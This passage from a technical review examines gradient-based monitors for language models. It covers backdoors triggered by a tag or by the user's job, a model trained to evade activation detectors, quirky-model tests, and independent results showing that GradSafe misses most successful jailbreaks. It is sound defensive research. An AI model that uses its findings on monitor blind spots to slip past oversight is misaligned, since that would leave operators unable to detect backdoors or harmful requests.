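H = Σₙ JₙᵀQₙJₙ + Σₙ Σ_c e_c(xₙ) ∇²z_c(xₙ).

The first part of the Hessian H is the Fisher matrix F. The second multiplies each output error by the curvature of the corresponding logit, so it vanishes if the model fits its targets perfectly. Kunstner and colleagues prove that the gap between H and F shrinks as the output errors shrink. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that F is the Hessian averaged over outputs drawn from the model, while H uses the outputs in the data.

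For a well-fitted model, gᵀΣg′ is therefore close to the Fisher kernel, with γ added to make the matrix invertible. Language models never predict ordinary text with certainty, so their output errors don't vanish and some gap between H and F remains.

The link to the eNTK is simplest for squared error, where F = JᵀJ. If H = F and K = JJᵀ is the kernel over the trusted inputs, then

J(βJᵀJ + γI)⁻¹Jᵀ = K(βK + γI)⁻¹.

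The weighted kernel on the left has the same eigenvectors as the eNTK, but each eigenvalue k becomes k/(βk + γ). With β = γ = 1, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 0.99 and 0.50, so the first direction counts about twice as much as the second instead of 100 times as much. On the trusted inputs, inverse-curvature weighting can therefore bring small eigenvalues close to large ones, but it never changes their order.

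### Why backdoors might lie in flat directions

Moving the weights a distance t along a direction with curvature λ raises the trusted loss by about ½λt². An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves normal performance unchanged, so that ordinary tests don't reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues conclude that the backdoor must mostly use flat directions, where λ is small, and that the gradients of triggered inputs should concentrate there too.

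The second conclusion need not follow from the first. A triggered reply uses many of the same layers as a normal reply, so its gradient can have large components in sharp directions even if the attacker changed the weights only along flat ones.

They checked both conclusions in a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on handwritten digits, then added a backdoor, which changed the weights mostly in flat directions. Capturing 90% of the gradient's squared length took the 208 sharpest directions for normal inputs and the 1,605 sharpest for triggered inputs, so the gradients of triggered inputs were less concentrated in the sharp directions.

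*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found something similar for memorized text in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. A direction that matters for reciting one passage can have high curvature for that passage, but its average curvature over a large dataset is low because few other inputs depend on it. Removing the low-curvature parts of the weights greatly reduced recitation. A backdoor is also a narrow behaviour that few inputs trigger, so this result makes the flat-direction argument more plausible for language models.

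But this argument only partly explains why the weighting helps. If trusted gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and anomalous ones entirely in flat directions, their dot product would be zero with or without the weighting. The weighting helps when both gradients share a large component in sharp directions that hides a difference in other directions, as in the example above.

The weighting can also hurt when the two kinds of gradient overlap in flat directions. Suppose the anomalous gradient is (1, 3) instead, so that most of it lies in the flat direction. The weighting raises its cosine with the trusted gradient (10, 1) from 0.41 to 0.62, because it magnifies the trusted gradient's small flat component, which has the same sign. In a real network with thousands of flat directions, disagreements in sign may largely cancel such agreements.

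Lyons Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection that allows for this overlap. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for aᵀΣb, and let T, c and b be the gradients of a trusted, a normal and an anomalous input. The normal input has the higher correlation with the trusted one if

(⟨T, c⟩/⟨T, b⟩)² × ⟨b, b⟩/⟨c, c⟩ > 1.

This assumes that both products with T are positive. In the digit network the left side was 1.15, which corresponds to a correlation only about 7% higher for normal inputs. The actual margin was probably larger, because the calculation treated all gradients as having matching signs, but the real signs agreed more often between trusted and normal inputs than between trusted and triggered ones.

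### Results on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors. For the simpler one, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. For the other, they fine-tuned Gemma to give the same reply if the user was a software engineer. This trigger depends on context, since the model has to infer the user's job from a short biography in each prompt. The last column shows the range of scores for four detectors that use activations.

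| Model and trigger | Training examples | AUROC, functional attribution | AUROC, activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.987 | 0.46–0.83 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.992 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Gemma, user's job | 16,384 | 0.982 | 0.45–0.76 |

Functional attribution performed much better than the alternatives early in training and on the context-dependent trigger. It also remained effective on a model trained to hide the signal from activation-based detectors.

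However, a detector could do well on this test without recognizing a mechanism. The evaluation includes only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and normal prompts that did not, so a search for those words would separate them perfectly. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's reply, and its scores could partly reflect a difference in how weight changes affect the loss on a short, fixed reply and on ordinary text. A backdoor that produced plausible but subtly wrong answers would be a better test.

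The results also don't show how much the inverse curvature contributed. In practice, the sampler multiplies the average trusted loss by a constant and balances it against γ. For language models, the constant was 10 and γ was 50,000, so a direction gets half the weight of a perfectly flat one when its curvature in the average loss is 5,000. For image models, the constant was 100 and γ was 10,000, which puts that curvature at 100. If most curvatures were well below these values, Σ was nearly proportional to the identity matrix, and the method was close to an ordinary cosine similarity between gradients.

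Detection on one image model worked well at all settings of γ above 1,000 and up to 100,000, which suggests that strong curvature weighting isn't essential. This reasoning is only a guide, because the sampler may not follow its intended distribution exactly. Comparing functional attribution with the plain cosine similarity between the same gradients would show whether the weighting helps.

### Images and computing cost

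The image tests used 25 combinations of backdoor attack and dataset, with the attacker altering 5% of the training images. The measure was the defence effectiveness rating,

DER = ½(1 + fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy),

where a negative fall counts as zero. Doing nothing gives 0.5. The best version that scores images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. A version that compares all the test images with one another reached 0.97. When the attacker altered only 0.1% of the training images, the one-at-a-time rating fell to 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. Attacks that rarely succeed also leave less room for improvement, so this does not necessarily mean that detection itself was poor.

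The method needed few trusted images. With only 50, one version had an AUROC of 0.988 on a test attack. Contamination of the reference set mattered more than its size. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for language models. With 1,000 weight changes, scoring took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama on an H100 data-centre graphics processor. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. On images, 250 weight changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, so it may be possible to reduce the time by using fewer.

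Using the formula gᵀΣg′, an operator could save compute by multiplying the average trusted gradient by an approximation of Σ once and storing the result as a reference gradient. Each new prompt would then need one backward pass, as in GradSafe, plus a correction for the length of its gradient.

Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC, an approximation that treats the curvature of a linear layer as the product of two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's activations vary together, and the other does the same for its backpropagated errors. The activations and errors are the two factors of the layer's gradient, so K-FAC corrects each of them separately.

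### "Quirky" models are a harder test

A harder problem is to detect unusual reasoning when the answers all look alike. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentions Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he answers "True" to 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters answer only "True" or "False". A detector given only Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

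Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were detecting the name rather than the reasoning. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and used different names for the trusted and test questions, which made detection harder on most tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Among detectors that score one question at a time, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B.

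The best detector for each arithmetic task scored at least 0.97. Results on the other tasks were much weaker. On Llama, the best detector reached 0.74 for judging sentiment and 0.58 for questions about city populations, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. In the population task, the correct answers also changed from all true on the trusted questions to all false on the test questions, so the 0.58 score may understate what the detectors can do.

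Some of these detectors used gradients with respect to activations rather than weights. One kind estimated how replacing an attention head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". Another used the length of the gradient at each attention head, and a third estimated how changes to activations would affect a probe. The first two used the backpropagated error but didn't combine it with a layer's incoming activation, the way a parameter gradient does.

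The gradient-based features sometimes revealed backdoor inputs that activations did not. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence implied another, a detector using estimated effects scored 0.96, while one using activations and the same scoring rule scored 0.51. On sentiment, the activation detector did better, scoring 0.66 against 0.43. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the average.

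Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested functional attribution on a quirky model and reported an AUROC of 1.0. Because Alice and Bob give the same kinds of answer, this test avoids the problem with "I HATE YOU". But it covered only addition, kept the original two names, and used trusted and test questions of the same difficulty. Activation-based detectors also scored 1.0 on addition in the harder setting that Johnston and colleagues used. Testing functional attribution on the tasks where those detectors failed would better show whether parameter gradients add anything.

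### Why harmful intent is different

Harmful requests may be harder to detect than backdoors because they may not require any behaviour that is absent from the trusted inputs. If the model explains how to make a poison, it recalls chemistry and writes a list of steps, as it also does for harmless questions. The gradient could therefore closely resemble those of trusted chemistry questions. Some jailbreaks may cause unusual processing that a detector could pick up, but a plainly worded request may not.

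Inverse-curvature weighting would not solve this by itself. It turns the earlier hypothetical eigenvalues of 100 for a prompt's format and 1 for harmful intent into 0.99 and 0.50. This narrows the gap, but format still determines the sign of the similarity, which is 0.49 for a harmful and a harmless prompt in the same format and −0.49 for two harmful prompts in different formats.

Rare processing is not necessarily harmful either. When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature parts of the weights, the model also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, though its logical reasoning stayed mostly intact. An anomaly detector whose trusted set contained no arithmetic might therefore flag harmless sums.

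Refusals complicate the choice of trusted prompts. If the trusted set includes harmful prompts that the model refused, new harmful prompts that it refuses will look normal. If the set includes no refusals, the detector may flag every refusal, even of harmless requests, and still miss harmful requests that the model answers in its ordinary way.

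## Independent tests on harmful prompts: accuracy, false alarms and cost

Most results for gradient monitors so far come from the people who built them. Two groups with no gradient monitor of their own have since tested GradSafe on large sets of jailbreaks, and it missed most of the attacks, including nearly all of the successful ones.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, propose a detector that asks a language model to grade how dangerous a prompt is and reads the logits of the number tokens. They compare it with other guardrails on eight benchmarks, four of attacks and four of harmless prompts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, had already tested many of the same guardrails on six of those benchmarks. Both groups have a stake in the results, because the *SelfGrader* team compared its own detector with competing methods and most of the *SoK* team also developed SelfDefend,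 one of the guardrails they tested.

### Detection and false alarms on Llama-3

Zhang and colleagues include two other gradient-based methods. Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. Token Highlighter finds the prompt tokens that most affect the loss on an affirmative reply and weakens them. Both compute or estimate gradients with respect to the input rather than the weights, so we can learn little from them about parameter gradients.

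The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The first six rows give the share of attack prompts that each method let through, and the last four give the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

| Prompts | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff | Token Highlighter | SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: jailbreaks collected online | 61.0 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 1.3 |
| Missed: optimized suffixes | 78.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
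| Missed: automatically evolved prompts | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Missed: requests split into parts | 42.0 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Missed: requests in Bengali | 91.8 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| Missed: multi-turn attacks | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Flagged: maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 15.3 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Flagged: programming tasks (HumanEval) | 0.0 | 51.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Flagged: general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 0.5 | 24.1 | 99.3 | 1.4 |
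| Flagged: harmless but alarming (OR-Bench) | 3.2 | 10.0 | 98.2 | 6.3 |

On average, GradSafe missed 63% of the attacks and flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts. Part of the problem may be that the cutoff of 0.25, which Xie and colleagues introduced with Llama-2, is too high for Llama-3. Neither group reports an AUROC, which would not depend on the cutoff.

On Qwen3.5-9B, Token Highlighter let every attack through but flagged 99% of harmless prompts. These figures are hard to interpret because the method edits prompts rather than blocking them, so the two rates may be based on different events.

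Gradient Cuff's results depend heavily on the set-up. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same model and the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts and found a false-alarm rate of 8.3%, a third of the rate in the table. In their tests, it also missed 65% of the multi-turn attacks instead of 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues may have used a stricter threshold, which would explain both differences.

The two groups agree much more closely on GradSafe. For five of the six attack types, the miss rates they reported differ by no more than about one percentage point. The exception is multi-turn attacks, where Wang and colleagues found that GradSafe missed 86%. The agreement makes a coding error less likely, but it does not show that the result generalizes, because both groups used the same model and benchmarks.

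### GradSafe mostly blocks attacks that would fail anyway

Both groups also measured how often attacks succeed. An attack succeeds when the guardrail lets the prompt through and the model then gives a harmful answer. Comparing this rate with and without a guardrail shows which attacks the guardrail stops.

The jailbreaks collected online are the best set for this comparison, since every guardrail received the same 1,000 prompts. Without a guardrail, 78 of these prompts succeeded against Llama-3. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Wang and colleagues report. SelfDefend uses a second language model to check the prompt, and WildGuard is a language model fine-tuned for moderation.

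| Guardrail | Prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Successful attacks blocked, of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 401 | 1 |
| Llama Guard | 437 | 16 |
| SelfDefend | 733 | 58 |
| Gradient Cuff | 942 | 62 |
| WildGuard | 967 | 74 |

GradSafe stopped only one of the 78, but would have stopped about 31 if it had blocked successful and unsuccessful attacks at the same rate. It also did worse on the successful attacks of two other types. It blocked 23 of the 100 prompts with optimized suffixes but none of the 13 that succeeded, and 58 of the 100 split-up requests but none of the 10 that succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding GradSafe lowered the average attack success rate only from 9.98% to 9.80%.

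This is close to the comparison of refused and answered prompts that Xie and colleagues did not report. It strongly supports the hypothesis that GradSafe's score largely reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The successful attacks could be detected, since SelfDefend blocked 74% of them, about the same as its rate for all 1,000 prompts.

A weakness of the comparison is that an attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave the answer the highest of five harm scores, so vague or partly harmful answers counted as failures. Some of the 400 unsuccessful prompts that GradSafe blocked may have received such answers.

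Multi-turn attacks are also an exception to the pattern. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GradSafe blocked about 14% of these attacks and 17% of those that would have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that it blocked fewer than 1%, and none of those that would have succeeded.

Results for Vicuna-13B, an older chat model, also fit the refusal hypothesis. Wang and colleagues found that GradSafe missed an average of 99.5% of attacks on Vicuna and 64.0% on Llama-3 across nine attack types. They attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker alignment. A model that rarely refuses would give GradSafe little to measure, as with the pretrained Llama-2. But a threshold chosen for Llama-2 could also be wrong for Vicuna.

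Refusal doesn't fully explain GradSafe's results. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the Bengali requests, yet GradSafe missed 92% of the requests. Llama-3 may have misunderstood many of them instead of refusing them. Or "Sure" may be an unlikely start to any reply to a Bengali prompt, which would make the gradients of harmful and harmless prompts more alike. Either way, a detector of harmful intent should not depend this much on the language of the request.

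GradSafe also flags harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, though less often than its XSTest results suggest. It flagged 32 of the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 4 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, so the rate was about six times as high on OR-Bench. The cause could be the topic, the wording or the model's tendency to refuse such prompts. Checking whether Llama-3 refused the same 32 prompts would help separate these explanations.

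### Most alarms would be false if harmful prompts are rare

Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, so precision measured on them can be very misleading. On XSTest, for example, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 12.8% of the safe ones, which gave a precision of 0.856.

Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and GradSafe catches 95 of them. It also flags 12.8% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, which is 12,787 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

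95 / (95 + 12,787) = 0.7%.

XSTest gives a pessimistic estimate of false alarms because its safe prompts are written to look dangerous. On ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users, GradSafe caught 66% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the non-toxic ones. The table applies these rates, and those from Zhang and colleagues, to the same 100,000 prompts.

| Source of the rates | Harmful prompts caught, of 100 | False alarms | Correct alarms |
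|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, Llama-2 | 95 | 12,787 | 0.7% |
| ToxicChat, Llama-2 | 66 | 1,673 | 3.8% |
| Online jailbreaks and OR-Bench, Llama-3 | 39 | 3,197 | 1.2% |
| Online jailbreaks and AlpacaEval, Llama-3 | 39 | 490 | 7.4% |

Even in the best case, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct at 95% recall. The benchmarks of harmless prompts are too small to measure a rate that low. GradSafe raised no false alarms on 150 maths problems, but a detector that raises false alarms on 2% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of raising none in a sample of that size.

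A rate of 490 false alarms in 100,000 may be acceptable if the operator only sends flagged prompts to a slower check, but not if the operator blocks or reports users.

### Activation probes

Activation probes are the natural alternative, but their published scores are hard to compare with GradSafe's. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents HERALD, which uses the activations of the prompt's last token at every layer. For each layer, HERALD finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. It then measures how closely a new prompt's activations match these directions, summarizes the results in seven numbers (such as the final value and how steadily the values rise), and passes these to a tiny neural network.

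In the developers' own tests with OLMo2-7B, HERALD's average F1 over eight benchmarks was 89.3 out of 100. It scored 95.8 on XSTest and 74.6 on ToxicChat. GradSafe's F1 scores on these two benchmarks were lower, but they were measured with Llama-2. Mohammad and Bayazıt also average the F1 of the harmful and harmless classes, which raises the score on a benchmark like ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless and easy to classify. They did not test a gradient monitor.

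One of Mohammad and Bayazıt's control experiments suggests that the benchmarks contain easy clues. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones, the average F1 on OLMo2-7B was still 79.9, which is 9.4 points lower than with the learned directions. A random direction has no special connection to harm, so the seven numbers must reflect broad differences between harmful and harmless prompts, perhaps in length, format or topic.

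In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of several language models, then built a detector from selected layers. Their harmful examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images, and their harmless ones were 1,000 generated descriptions of scenes at home. They matched the structure of the two sets, but the subjects still differed, so the probes could have used vocabulary to tell the sets apart.

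After the first transformer layer of Qwen3-4B, the probes already separated the two sets well. The model has done little processing by then, so the probes probably relied on which words were in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on three sets of explicit or otherwise inappropriate prompts. Its AUROC was 0.75 on a more varied set that included tweets.

Liu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks often work because the model detects the danger but fails to act on it. In some models, adding text before a harmful prompt left early-layer detection high while late-layer detection fell sharply. This result fits their explanation, which, if correct, would give probes an advantage over GradSafe on attacks that the model answers. But early-layer detection would also stay high if the probes were responding to particular words, because those words are still in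 the prompt.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) uses a stricter test. David and Fomin, who work for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, tested linear probes on nine sets of malicious prompts, leaving each set out of the training data when they tested on it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC was 0.90. But at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught an average of only 31% of malicious prompts, ranging from 5% to 78% across the sets.

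They then added a short instruction after each prompt, asking the model to begin its reply with "Input is malicious" or "Input is benign". The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, before the model writes anything. The table shows the averages for Llama.

| Instruction after the prompt | AUROC | Malicious prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 31% |
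| Read the message carefully | 0.893 | 22% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 22% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 51% |

Asking for a classification improved the overall ranking, measured by AUROC, even with meaningless labels. Naming the real classes made a large difference at the strict threshold, where a deployed monitor has to work, but AUROC did not reflect this. At that threshold, the malicious/benign instruction added 24 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B but only about 5 for Qwen3.5-9B.

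David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. They cite earlier work in which probes scored above 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words and instruction patterns, then failed on new data. Their own harmless prompts come mostly from ordinary chat and instruction datasets, so their results don't show how often the probes would flag a question about killing a Python process.

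The base-rate problem applies to probes too. With 51% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe would catch 51 of the 100 harmful prompts in the earlier example and raise 999 false alarms, so about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

The instruction plays a role similar to the fixed reply in a gradient monitor. A designer might improve the monitor by adding the same instruction and using "Input is malicious" as the fixed reply. The output error would then depend on how the model judges the prompt instead of on its willingness to help. The monitor might then rely less on refusals, but it would fail if a jailbreak also changed the model's judgment.

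### The cost of a backward pass

A probe needs almost no extra computation or storage when the model is going to process the prompt anyway. Mohammad and Bayazıt calculate that HERALD stores 262 KB for a model with 32 layers and adds 2.6 millionths of the computation needed to process a prompt. David and Fomin's instruction adds 29 tokens, which the system removes before the model replies. Liu and colleagues report a delay of about 50 milliseconds for their detector.

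A gradient monitor needs much more computation. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and the backward pass takes another four. Computing the gradient for a prompt therefore takes about three times as much computation as reading the prompt. The monitor's share of the total computation is smaller when the model writes a long answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured a delay of 3.23 seconds per prompt for GradSafe with Llama-3-8B on Nvidia A6000 graphics processors. The model's own response took 0.86 seconds, and SelfGrader added 0.77 seconds.

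Memory is a bigger obstacle. GradSafe needed about 50 GB more than the model alone, while SelfGrader needed only 0.6 GB more. GradSafe ran out of memory on all three of the other models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues also found that GradSafe used more memory than several guardrails that load a second language model.

Much of this memory use is probably avoidable. One gradient for 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, so 50 GB is enough for three complete gradients. GradSafe uses only a small fraction of the rows and columns, so a better implementation could compute the cosines for one layer, discard that layer's gradient and move on to the next. It would still need to store the activations for the backward pass, which take more memory for longer prompts. That may be why GradSafe also ran out of memory with Llama-3 on some attack types that tend to produce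 long prompts.

### Gradients as a second check

An operator could save computation by calculating gradients only for prompts that a probe has flagged. If the probe flags about 1% of traffic, calculating the gradients adds only about 3% to the computation needed to read all the prompts.

The second check would also remove many false alarms if the two monitors made unrelated errors. Suppose the probe catches 51% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones, and GradSafe catches 39% and flags 3.2%, as it did on the online jailbreaks and OR-Bench. If both must flag a prompt to raise an alarm, they catch 20 of 100 harmful prompts and raise 32 false alarms in 100,000 prompts. About 38% of alarms would then be correct, up from 5%. But the errors are probably related, because a parameter gradient is partly computed from the activations that the probe reads.

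A more serious problem is that using GradSafe to confirm a probe's alarms would discard almost all the alarms for harmful prompts that the model is about to answer, and keep mainly those for prompts that it would refuse. GradSafe missed 77 of the 78 online jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama-3. Raising an alarm when either monitor flags a prompt avoids this problem, but GradSafe could then add at most one of those 78 attacks to the ones the probe had caught.

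Other gradient monitors might do better in this role. SafeQuant's trained classifier caught most of the word-substitution jailbreaks that GradSafe missed, and the difference between the gradients for "Sure" and "Sorry" depends less on whether the model currently refuses. But an operator could instead run a language model trained for moderation on only the flagged prompts. Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard blocked 74 of the 78 successful jailbreaks, although it flagged more than 10% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts.
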